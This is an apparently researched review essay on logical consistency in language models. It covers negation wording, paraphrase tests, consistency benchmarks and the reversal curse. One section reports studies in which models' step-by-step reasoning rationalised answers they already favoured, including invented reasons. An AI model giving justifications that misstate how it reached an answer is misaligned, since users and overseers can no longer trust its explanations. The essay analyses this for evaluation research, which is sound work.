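The case for a charitable reading is much stronger for some yes/no questions. A lawyer who asks "Is it not correct that you were there?" expects "yes" to mean that the witness was there. Read literally, the same "yes" would mean that the witness was not there. "Is it incorrect that you were there?" doesn't have this ambiguity.

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (July 2026), Hasan, Greff and Grissom gave 29 models short inferences about what is possible, probable or certain. For example, a prompt might say that Savir must be at the party, then ask whether it is incorrect that Savir will probably be there. Matched questions used "not correct" instead of "incorrect" and "not valid" instead of "invalid". Across all the models, accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not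 valid". The gap was far larger for some of the strongest models.

| Model | Accuracy, "incorrect" or "invalid" | Accuracy, "not correct" or "not valid" | Share of "yes" answers, prefix | Share of "yes" answers, "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |
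| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 26.1% | 25.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The top three models scored too low in the "not" column for confusion or a habit of saying "yes" to be the explanation. "Yes" was the literal answer to 4 in 15 of these questions, so a model that always said "yes" would score 27%. DeepSeek-R1 scored about that, and the top three scored less. If those three took "Is it not correct that ...?" as a request for agreement, their "wrong" answers would be right and their "right" answers wrong. Sonnet 4.6 would then score about 83%, Opus 4.7 about 79% and Gemma 4 12B about 86%, which is at least as good as their scores on the unambiguous form. The models probably followed the inference much as they did on that form, but understood the question differently.

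Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the "not" form is ambiguous, but they have no human baseline to show how people would read it. They turned step-by-step reasoning off, or set it low, wherever a model allowed this. Accuracy was lowest, at 29.2%, on "Does it not follow that ...?", which also sounds like an appeal for agreement. It was 56.5% on "Is it not probable that ...?", so the word "not" alone doesn't cause the drop. Of the negative wordings they tried, "Is it false that ...?" produced the highest accuracy, 58.4%, and it is also the safer choice for a consistency check.

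### "Should" and "should not"

Moral questions are harder to score because, when an action is allowed but not required, a person can consistently answer no to both "Should I do this?" and "Should I not do this?"

In *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (2026), Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, but he could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, separately, with "He should not rob the store". Disagreeing with the second counted as endorsing the robbery. Across all the dilemmas, four small open models appeared to endorse the action 24% of the time with the "should" wording and 77% with "should not". Elkins and Chun first presented this as evidence that models read prohibitions as permissions.

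The 77% is misleading. It means that the small models agreed with "should not" only 23% of the time, almost the same as their 24% for "should". They mostly disagreed with both wordings, which is inconsistent but doesn't show that they favor robbery. If a model answers consistently, its two rates of agreement should add up to about 100%, leaving aside cases where it thinks the action is optional. The total was 46% for the small open models, 92% for the American commercial models, and 116% for the Chinese commercial models.

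In a revised version of the paper, Elkins and Chun had two people read 198 of the responses, including the explanations. Of 102 responses that had been scored as endorsements, 39 did not endorse the action, and in 25 of those the explanation opposed it. The models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before writing any explanation, which may have contributed to the conflict. Only one response in the sample treated the action as allowed but not required, so that possibility explains very little. With these corrections, the estimated rate of real endorsement was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) audited 23 models and converted answers into endorsements in a similar way, so those results need the same caution.

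In the revised version, Elkins and Chun also note that the experiment measured the models' opinions on dilemmas and did not test whether they obey an instruction such as "do not approve this loan". They leave that question, and a comparison with people, to future work. Their results suggest that reasoning before answering helps. Grok 4.1's apparent endorsement varied across the two simple wordings and two more complicated ones by 47 percentage points without reasoning and by 20 with it.

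## Paraphrases and changes of context

Rewording a question should not change the answer, unlike negating it, which should reverse the answer. This property, paraphrase invariance, is the simplest consistency check to state. $P$ is "$x_2$ means the same as $x_1$", and $Q$ is $y_1 = y_2$.

Elazar and colleagues introduced the check to language models in 2021 with ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts, each worded several ways. BERT-family models often contradicted themselves when the wording changed, as de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues recount in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026).

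### Why sound paraphrases are hard to write

It is hard to be sure that two wordings ask the same thing. "Did the minister resign over the scandal?" leaves open whether the minister resigned at all, but "Was it the scandal that made the minister resign?" presupposes the resignation. Someone who knows the minister is still in office could answer no to the first question and object to the second.

Synonyms can also spoil a question. In an example from *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), a program reworded a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow. It changed the answer "hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities", although it had instructions to keep technical terms. Someone who knows the theory by name may not recognize the reworded answer.

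A language model can misread the question it is rewording. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a survey question that was incomplete without its answer options. Given only the question, GPT-5.6-Sol misread it and wrote five versions that didn't fit the original options. When it was also given the options, all five versions fit.

### Wording that asks for agreement

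Like negative questions, questions that seek agreement hint at the answer the asker wants. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes/no questions in four ways: using synonyms, antonyms, a phrase that seeks agreement, and a phrase that seeks it more strongly. Many models said yes more often when the question sought agreement, and antonyms caused particular trouble. Some of these tendencies were present before the models' final training to be helpful assistants.

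But hints don't always have this effect. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that adding "right?" to a question reduced agreement by an average of 7.2 percentage points across 106 models. Some models did agree more, but much of this increase seems to have come from a bias toward the word "yes". When the letters A and B replaced "yes" and "no", MythoMax's increase fell from 32 points to 4, and Qwen-2.5-72B's disappeared.

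Opinion questions have no answer key, but a model's opinion still shouldn't depend on the phrasing. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases that people had checked. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "neither". DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were less stable.

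According to *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to paraphrases of a question about values roughly 85% of the time. One of the nine models did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight did so 100% of the time. Perfect consistency on these questions is therefore not a sign that a model answers as people do.

### Reworded benchmarks

The largest of these studies used questions that do have an answer key. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini reword about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, five times each. They kept the answer options and their order unchanged and tested 34 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024.

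On average, models gave more than one answer across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models also scored lower on the rewordings than on the original wording. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 models did worse, five did about the same and one did better. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark (1 would mean an identical order). A benchmark can therefore show which models are better while overstating how well they do.

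Some of the changed answers may be due to faulty rewording. Lunardi and colleagues defend their paraphrases by showing that models gave more distinct answers as the number of wordings grew. But adding a wording can never reduce the number of distinct answers, and a faulty one would tend to increase it. They also instructed GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments, which is risky for HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks how an unfinished passage continues. They leave manual checks to future work.

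Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models on vocabulary and grammar changes separately. Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.7 points on average, while grammatical changes, such as making active sentences passive, lowered it by only 1.6. They conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on abstract grammar. That may be right, but part of the gap could come from damaged questions, because the synonym versions also altered the answer options, as in the Maslow example.

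### Are larger models steadier?

In their study, de Zarzà and colleagues report that larger models are less robust than smaller ones from the same family. They gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems in eight versions, including paraphrases, reordered facts and added business or academic settings. Their results include three pairs of models from the same family:

| Model | Average change in score | Versions with almost no change | Similarity of reasoning |
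|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.049 | 79.6% | 0.914 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.072 | 69.7% | 0.891 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 0.086 | 50.7% | 0.832 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 0.109 | 67.1% | 0.878 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.211 | 27.0% | 0.527 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.143 | 64.5% | 0.772 |

Only the Qwen3 pair supports the claim. The larger gpt-oss model was steadier on all three measures, and the larger Hermes model on two of them.

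The scores are also a poor measure of correctness. They compare the text of a solution with a reference text, so a solution with one wrong number can still score highly. Each model solved each version only once, with some randomness. One of the eight versions added misleading contrasts, which the paper acknowledges don't strictly preserve the meaning. The 1,024-token limit on solutions may have cut off models that reason at length.

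Other studies disagree about whether larger models are less sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that two small models varied several times more with the prompt's wording than two large ones. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found no reliable relationship between size and sensitivity among ten models of 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. In the tests by Kostić and colleagues, larger models lost less accuracy on two benchmarks but more on MMLU, where they also had more accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 1B started at 25.7% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve, and lost 0.9 points when synonyms were substituted, while gpt-oss-120b started at 86.1% and lost 9.7. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that small models trained for invariance to paraphrasing became about as consistent as much larger ones.

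### Changing the instructions around a question

A test can keep the question the same and change its context. Developers usually give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message, and they may also tell it to reason step by step. In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, Subramaniam tested whether changing these instructions makes a model's answers to related questions conflict.

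Four models answered 120 pairs of related questions under six combinations of instructions. Subramaniam found that contradictions were roughly twice as common when the two questions in a pair came with different instructions as when they came with the same ones. The pairs with the same instructions serve as a baseline for the contradictions that the models would have produced anyway.

Some of the pairs tested deduction, where the conclusion must follow. Others tested induction, which generalizes from examples, or abduction, which looks for the best explanation. Contradictions were most common in the abductive pairs. Step-by-step reasoning reduced contradictions in deduction but increased them in abduction. A contradiction is clearer evidence of error in deduction than in abduction, where two explanations can both be reasonable and different instructions may legitimately lead a model to prefer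 one over the other.

### Humanity's First Exam

Much newer models still have trouble being right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change details of a picture. The correct answer may differ between variants, so they are not strict paraphrases, and the models had to answer correctly rather than just consistently.

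Each model answered every question six times. If it was right $c_j$ times on question $j$, its score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4},$$

the probability that four replies to each question, drawn at random from the six, are all correct. This is a strict standard. With one wrong reply out of 24, the score falls from 1 to 1/3.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
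|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on whole families. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so error rates on everyday questions may well be lower. People working without tools got 91% of the original questions right on a single try. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated tries, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

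Gemini 4 Carbon's errors cluster on particular questions. If it had an independent 4.4% chance of error on each reply, it would get all 16 right only 49% of the time, but it did so 80.5% of the time. The errors hardly cluster in particular families, though. Treating the four questions in a family as unrelated predicts a score of 77.4%, close to the actual 80.5%, so a model that fails one question usually gets the related ones right.

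Different models often fail the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which received 78 wrong replies, while the other three received 11 in total. That variant may be harder than the others, so its failures are weak evidence that the models are sensitive to small changes in themselves.

Kelly and colleagues had another model read the failed replies and label their causes, and it attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and miscounting objects. A second model attributed 72% of the same failures to visual perception.

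More reasoning did little to reduce visual errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its family score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. A model that miscounts the mugs in a scene can reason correctly from that count and still give a wrong answer.

Other failures do involve reasoning. In 42 cases, mostly from smaller models, the step-by-step reasoning reached the correct result but the final answer was different. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

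### Separating consistency from accuracy

A perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent, so a model can become more consistent just by getting more answers right. If it is right 95% of the time on each of two wordings of a question, both answers are right in at least 90% of cases, so they must agree at least that often.

Weak models can be consistent without being accurate. Among the larger models that Lunardi and colleagues tested, consistency rose with accuracy, but among the smaller ones it fell. Lunardi and colleagues were unsure why, but their accuracy figures suggest a reason. Four models, including Falcon 7B and two versions of BLOOM, had the same scores as one another on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%. This would happen if they all picked the same option number for every question. A model that did this would be perfectly consistent but right only about a quarter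 of the time.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, control for accuracy in a study of consistency between languages. They asked models for the same facts in up to 13 languages and tried prompts that had the model work through the question in another language first. They then sorted pairs of answers into three groups: both right, one right and both wrong. If the new method improves consistency only by improving accuracy, its consistency should be

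$$\sum_{s} P_{\text{old}}(\text{consistent} \mid s)\, P_{\text{new}}(s),$$

where $s$ is the group. This formula combines the old method's consistency within each group with the new method's mix of groups.

Suppose that under the old method, answers agree in 98% of pairs where both are right, 5% of pairs where only one is right, and 30% of pairs where both are wrong. If the new method puts 60%, 20% and 20% of pairs in these groups, the formula predicts 65.8% consistency. If measured consistency is 72%, accuracy leaves about 6 points unexplained.

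Diskind and colleagues got their strongest gain, 6 points more than predicted, by having the model work through each question in a fixed set of languages and combining the answers. Letting the model choose one language gave a gain of 4.3 points.

This extra consistency isn't necessarily an improvement. Two right answers nearly always agree, and a right answer almost never agrees with a wrong one, so most of the extra agreement probably comes from the model making the same mistake in both languages. This is unsurprising when the set of languages is fixed, because the model uses the same set whichever language the question is in.

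### What sensitivity to wording reveals about reasoning

A model that changes its answer when a question is soundly paraphrased has not shown grounded reasoning on that question, but it may still know the fact. Diskind and colleagues found that models asked directly got 55% of answers right on one benchmark, but when the models worked through each question in a set of languages, they reached the right answer at least once for 86% of the questions. The researchers note that some of these correct answers will be lucky. *Exploring coherence of LLMs in multilingual question answering* cites earlier work in which considering several paraphrases together improved accuracy. This also suggests that a single wording can fail to bring out what a model knows.

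A changed answer may also mean that the model gave two answers nearly equal probability. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on reworded mathematical theorems and found consistency rates from 54% to 84%. Repeating the same wording produced almost no variation, so the paper attributes the differences to wording. But the models were set to give their most probable answer each time. A model that gives "true" a slightly higher probability than "false" will answer "true" on every repeat, and a trivial rewording may change its answer to "false".

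Invariance is even weaker evidence of good reasoning, since a model that always picks the same option is also invariant. As with negation, a better test also includes a small change that should alter the answer. A model that has memorized a riddle may solve every rewording of it and fail only when the key condition changes.

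## Questions whose answers imply one another

Logic also connects questions about different claims, so the answers to some determine the answers to others. Consistency tests use five main rules of this kind.

Contraposition turns "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A". The two statements are equivalent, so a model must accept both or reject both:

- If the shop is open, the lights are on.
- If the lights are not on, the shop is not open.

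Transitivity connects the two ends of a chain. A model that accepts the chain must accept the conclusion, but it can accept the conclusion without accepting the chain:

- Every albatross is a bird, and every bird is an animal.
- Every albatross is an animal.

De Morgan's laws cover what happens when "not" applies to "or" or "and". To deny "A or B" is to deny both parts, while to deny "A and B" is to say that at least one part is false:

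- It is false that the café sells tea or coffee.
- The café doesn't sell tea, and it doesn't sell coffee.

Quantifier rewriting replaces "all" with "some", or the reverse, and moves the "not":

- Not every swan is white.
- At least one swan is not white.

A reversed comparison swaps the two things being compared. Exactly one of the statements is true, unless the two things are equal:

- The Nile is longer than the Rhine.
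- The Rhine is longer than the Nile.

### Five versions of one question

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, used most of these rules to build CRTBench, a benchmark of 350 question families, with 50 in each of seven areas of logic. Each family has a base question and four reformulations, and the model must answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". In one family, the premises are that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, and the base question is whether the ground is wet. One reformulation states the rule about rain as a contrapositive. The other three are "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?", "Is the ground not wet?" and "Is the ground made wet?"

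A family passes only if all five answers are right. Gu and Chen ran the tests in April 2026, with these results:

| Model | Base question right | All five right | Passive voice | Single negation | Quantifier rewrite | Double negation | Contra-positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 90.0% | 84.6% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 98.0% | 94.0% | 70.0% | 92.3% | 94.5% |
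| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 99.0% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 95.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 94.0% | 96.9% | 93.3% | 93.1% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 94.3% | 98.6% | 83.1% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 98.6% |

The last five columns compare each reformulation with its base question, and seem to show how often the model's two answers agreed. Gu and Chen describe them as the share of families in which the model got both right, but this can't be correct, because Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96.9% for single negation and got only 95.1% of the base questions right in the same families. On De Morgan's laws, which the table omits, Sonnet 4 scored 96% and every other model 100%.

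GPT-5.4-mini almost always answered the base question correctly, but it failed two in five question families. Most of its failures were on contrapositives and double negations, and it rarely failed on the passive voice.

Some of the double negations, such as "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?", can sound like requests for agreement, as can the lawyer's "Is it not correct that you were there?" The capital letters favor the literal reading, but Gu and Chen did not test how people understand these questions. This ambiguity may explain some of GPT-5.4's errors on families with nested negations, of which it passed only half without reasoning.

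With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 94% of the nested-negation families. Its score also rose from 84% to 98% on common fallacies about "if" and from 86% to 100% on propositional logic. But its score on quantifiers fell from 92% to 20%, so its overall score stayed at 86.6%. Without the quantifier families, its overall score would have risen from 85.7% to 97.7%. Telling the models to think step by step made almost no difference.

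### Does "all" imply "some"?

The drop came entirely from answers of "cannot be determined". With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave that answer to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, compared with 5 without reasoning. All 119 were wrong according to the answer key. The other 131 answers were correct, so the model never answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no", or the reverse.

Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution, but the answer key may be part of the cause. If all unicorns are mammals, are some unicorns mammals? In traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, the answer is yes, because "all A are B" implies that there are As, an assumption logicians call existential import. In modern logic, "all A are B" means only that there is no A that isn't a B, which is true if there are no As. On that reading, "cannot be determined" is the correct answer.

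Test designers have to choose whether to assume that every group has members. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) does, and notes that this affects some of its labels. A 2026 competition on syllogisms, the two-premise arguments that Aristotle studied, made the same assumption. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) explains that one team had to add the missing "some" statements because standard theorem-proving software does not assume them. CRTBench's prompts don't mention the assumption, and Gu and Chen give no examples of the quantifier questions, so it is unclear how many labels depend on it.

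There is good evidence that reasoning models favor the modern reading. *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 24 forms of argument that traditional logic accepts, nine of which are invalid in modern logic because they assume that something exists. GPT-5 accepted the other 15 forms and rejected these nine every time, even when the argument was about things that exist. The prompt asked it to consider whether the groups were empty, an instruction that moved most models toward modern logic. Reasoning had a similar effect. The small model Qwen3 8B agreed with modern logic on 70% of English arguments about existing things without reasoning and on 98% with it.

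But a different convention can't explain all of GPT-5.4's abstentions. A double negation is equivalent to its base question, so a model that applied modern logic consistently would abstain on both or neither. GPT-5.4 abstained on 38 of the double negations and only 24 of the base questions, so in at least 14 families it answered the base question but abstained on the double negation. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, by Huang, Hou and colleagues, describes a failure that would fit these cases, in which models answer "unknown" even though the premises settle the question.

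Adding "assume that every group has at least one member" to the prompt would help separate the two explanations, because it should eliminate abstentions due to the convention but not those due to excessive caution.

### What a set-level score measures

CRTBench's family score measures accuracy as well as consistency. A model that gives five wrong answers fails the family, even if those answers are consistent with one another. Salla and colleagues checked only whether all the answers could be true of the same case, so a model whose answers were wrong but consistent could pass.

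*Hob-VL* (2026), a benchmark of logical questions about images, reports both consistency and accuracy for 3,000 pairs of questions linked by De Morgan's laws. A model that always answers "yes" never contradicts itself on these pairs and gets both answers right in half of them. One DeepSeek model almost always answered "no", with "yes" answers to under 2% of the questions written in symbols. It contradicted itself in only 3.3% of pairs, but its accuracy was 49.6%, about the same as guessing.

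*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* counts a failure only when a model accepts the premises in separate conversations and then denies a conclusion that follows from them, so a model that always answered "yes" would pass. The seven models tested failed in 17% to 58% of cases, depending on the type of logic and the number of steps. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

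Set-level scores can be far lower than accuracy. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, which has 493 sets of linked questions and 1,904 questions in total. Without the repair method that the paper also proposes, GPT-4.1 did best of the 18 models, with 83.0% accuracy but only 46.7% set-level consistency. The gap was between 36 and 57 percentage points for every model.

Much of this gap is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a set passes only if every answer in it is right. The sets contain about 3.9 questions on average, so if GPT-4.1's errors were independent of one another, the share of sets it passed would be about

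$$0.83^{1904/493} \approx 0.49.$$

Independent errors would produce a score of about 49%, close to GPT-4.1's actual 46.7%. If answers only had to be consistent with one another, some sets with errors would also pass. Independent errors would then produce a score above 49%, and GPT-4.1 would fall further short of it.

Near-independence is informative because answers drawn from a single belief should tend to be right or wrong together. Someone who thinks whales are fish will get many questions about whales wrong that someone who knows they are mammals would mostly get right. GPT-4.1 would pass about 83% of the sets if its errors were concentrated in as few sets as possible, and about 34% if each error fell in a different set. Assuming a set is passed only if every answer is right, its roughly 324 errors were spread over about 263 sets, or 1.2 errors per failed set.

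A model with a single, stable belief could also produce this pattern if it misread individual questions. The CRTBench results suggest this explanation for GPT-5.4-mini. If its errors were independent, multiplying its accuracy rates for the different versions predicts that it would pass about 59% of families, and it passed 60.3%. It got 98.9% of the base questions right, and its errors were concentrated in certain wordings. It therefore seems more likely to have had trouble with contrapositives and double negations than to have lacked a settled view about whether the ground is wet.

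The calculation also assumes that all questions are equally hard. Errors will cluster even without a shared belief if some sets are harder than others, and errors will be more spread out if every set contains one especially hard question. These effects could cancel out and make errors look independent when they are not.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, turned this kind of comparison into a score, though with the same assumption about difficulty. Suppose a test has $n$ pairs of questions and a model gets $a$ of the $2n$ answers right. If the right answers fell at random, the probability that exactly $c$ pairs would be completely right is

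$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}.$$

The denominator is the number of ways to place $a$ right answers among $2n$ questions. The numerator is the number of ways to choose the $c$ pairs with both answers right, the pairs with only one right, and which answer is right in each of those. The model's relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities from the lowest possible $c$ to its actual $c$. It is high if few equally accurate models would do better by chance.

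For example, suppose a model is tested on 100 pairs of questions. If it has 65% accuracy and answers both questions correctly in 45 pairs, its relative consistency is 93%. A second model with 75% accuracy and 55 fully correct pairs has a relative consistency of 37%. The second model is better by both of the usual measures, but it is slightly less consistent than expected from its accuracy.

### Recognizing a contradiction

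A model that would recognize a conflict between two answers when shown both could still contradict itself across separate conversations, because it never sees the answers together. *LogiConBench* (ICLR 2026) tests the ability to recognize conflicts between statements. Each prompt contains two to five statements, and the model must identify which combinations of true and false are possible. For example, "it is raining" and "it is raining or snowing" allow three of the four combinations, because the first statement can't be true while the second is false.

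When the prompt gave one combination and asked whether it led to a contradiction, the best models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast, usually answered correctly in 85% to 95% of cases. Some weaker models gave the same answer almost every time. With five statements and no worked examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized 95% of the consistent combinations but only 2% of the contradictory ones.

Listing every possible combination was much harder. GPT-5 did best, but even with worked examples that showed the reasoning, it got the whole list right only 34% of the time on average. With five statements, which have 32 combinations to consider, it did so 15.5% of the time. Most of the other models almost never produced a complete list. GPT-5's lists were often nearly right, with F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.83, so its low success rate is partly due to the strict scoring.

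The result for single combinations is more relevant here. A strong model can often tell that two of its answers conflict if someone puts them side by side, but in an ordinary conversation nobody does this. In the study of entailment failures, reminding models of the earlier premises, together with a second remedy, roughly halved the top models' failures.

### The same answer to opposite comparisons

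Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* that models also contradict themselves when comparing points on a line or working out relationships in a family tree. Smaller models were highly inconsistent, and even DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini made some errors.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked at how models justify such contradictions. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed comparisons, on topics such as the locations of places and the release dates of films. Each model answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered, correctly, that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its reason was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern.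 But when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered "no" in 126 of 200 replies. In one, its reason was that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted only systematic failures. The model had to be right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on its reverse, and its errors had to match a general leaning toward "yes" or "no" on that type of comparison. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini failed on 13.5% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04% (two pairs). The total rate of contradictions may be higher because these figures exclude occasional ones.

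In most failures, the model changed its facts, for example by giving a film a different release date when the question was reversed. This could happen because the model recalls different facts for different wordings. But in 18% of failures (the median across models), the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. Tests of the models' internal states also showed that the leaning was partly present before the reasoning began. This suggests that models sometimes produce arguments for an answer they already favor, although Arcuschin and colleagues do not claim to have proved it.

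They also estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous after filtering, so ambiguity could explain all of the best models' failures but only a minority of GPT-4o-mini's.

More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed slightly more often with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens than with one of 1,024. With the smaller budget, it often declined to answer for lack of information, and so avoided contradicting itself. With the larger one, it sometimes invented reasons for a "yes" or "no".

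### Correct and incorrect options

A tester can also reverse the instruction in a multiple-choice question. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, asked models which options were correct and, separately, which were incorrect. In one example, GPT-4 had to find the largest whole number $n$ for which $101n^2$ is at most 10,000. The options were 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. It correctly chose 9, but when asked for the incorrect options it listed 9, 10 and 11. It may have left out 7 and 8 because they satisfy the inequality, though neither is the largest number that does.

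To score a model, Ahn and Yin compare the set $D$ of options it calls correct with the options left over after removing the set $R$ that it calls incorrect. If $A$ is the set of all options, the score is

$$1 - \mathrm{F1}(D,\; A \setminus R),$$

where F1 measures how much two sets overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. In the example, the leftover options are 7 and 8, which don't overlap with 9, so the inconsistency score is 1, the worst possible. The average over three sets of questions was 0.40 for GPT-4 and between 0.60 and 0.80 for five open models.

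These scores overstate outright contradiction. If GPT-4 had listed only 10 and 11 as incorrect, it would still have scored 0.5, even though an incomplete list of wrong options doesn't conflict with calling 9 correct.

Difficulty with negation probably contributes to the inconsistency. Reminding GPT-4 that the incorrect options are the ones that aren't correct lowered its score on one set of questions. Models with higher inconsistency scores also tended to make more errors on a separate test of negation (correlation 0.67), but this comparison covered only six models.

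### The reversal curse

A model can sometimes state a fact in one direction but not in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". In their main experiment, as described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions of celebrities, paired them at random, and trained models on sentences such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". When they gave a model the description, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

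This is not a contradiction unless the model names someone else. It does show that learning a fact need not make its consequences available.

Swapping A and B can also make a true statement false, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, "every albatross is a bird" becomes "every bird is an albatross". A fair test uses the inverse relation, so that "A is the parent of B" becomes "B is the child of A".

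*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traced the problem partly to training models to predict the next word, which teaches them to produce Barrington's description after her name, but not her name after the description. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore trained models on text in reverse order as well as in its normal order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions.

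Later work tested whether models lack the concept of an inverse relation or just can't retrieve facts in the opposite order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on small models trained from scratch on invented families. When the training text stated only that A is the father of B, the models could still identify A's son, with over 95% accuracy under the best conditions. This requires knowing how "father" and "son" are related, but B still comes after A, as it did in training. Accuracy dropped sharply when the question gave B and asked for A. With enough varied examples, the models could also apply the relation to new names in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the order of the words rather than a failure to understand the relation.

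Training in both directions can teach a model to answer reversed questions without linking the two directions inside the model. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden parts of sentences. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, this method gave 45% accuracy for Gemma 3 4B and 86% for a version of BERT, while ordinary training gave close to 0%. When the training never required the models to predict the name, accuracy fell to 0%.

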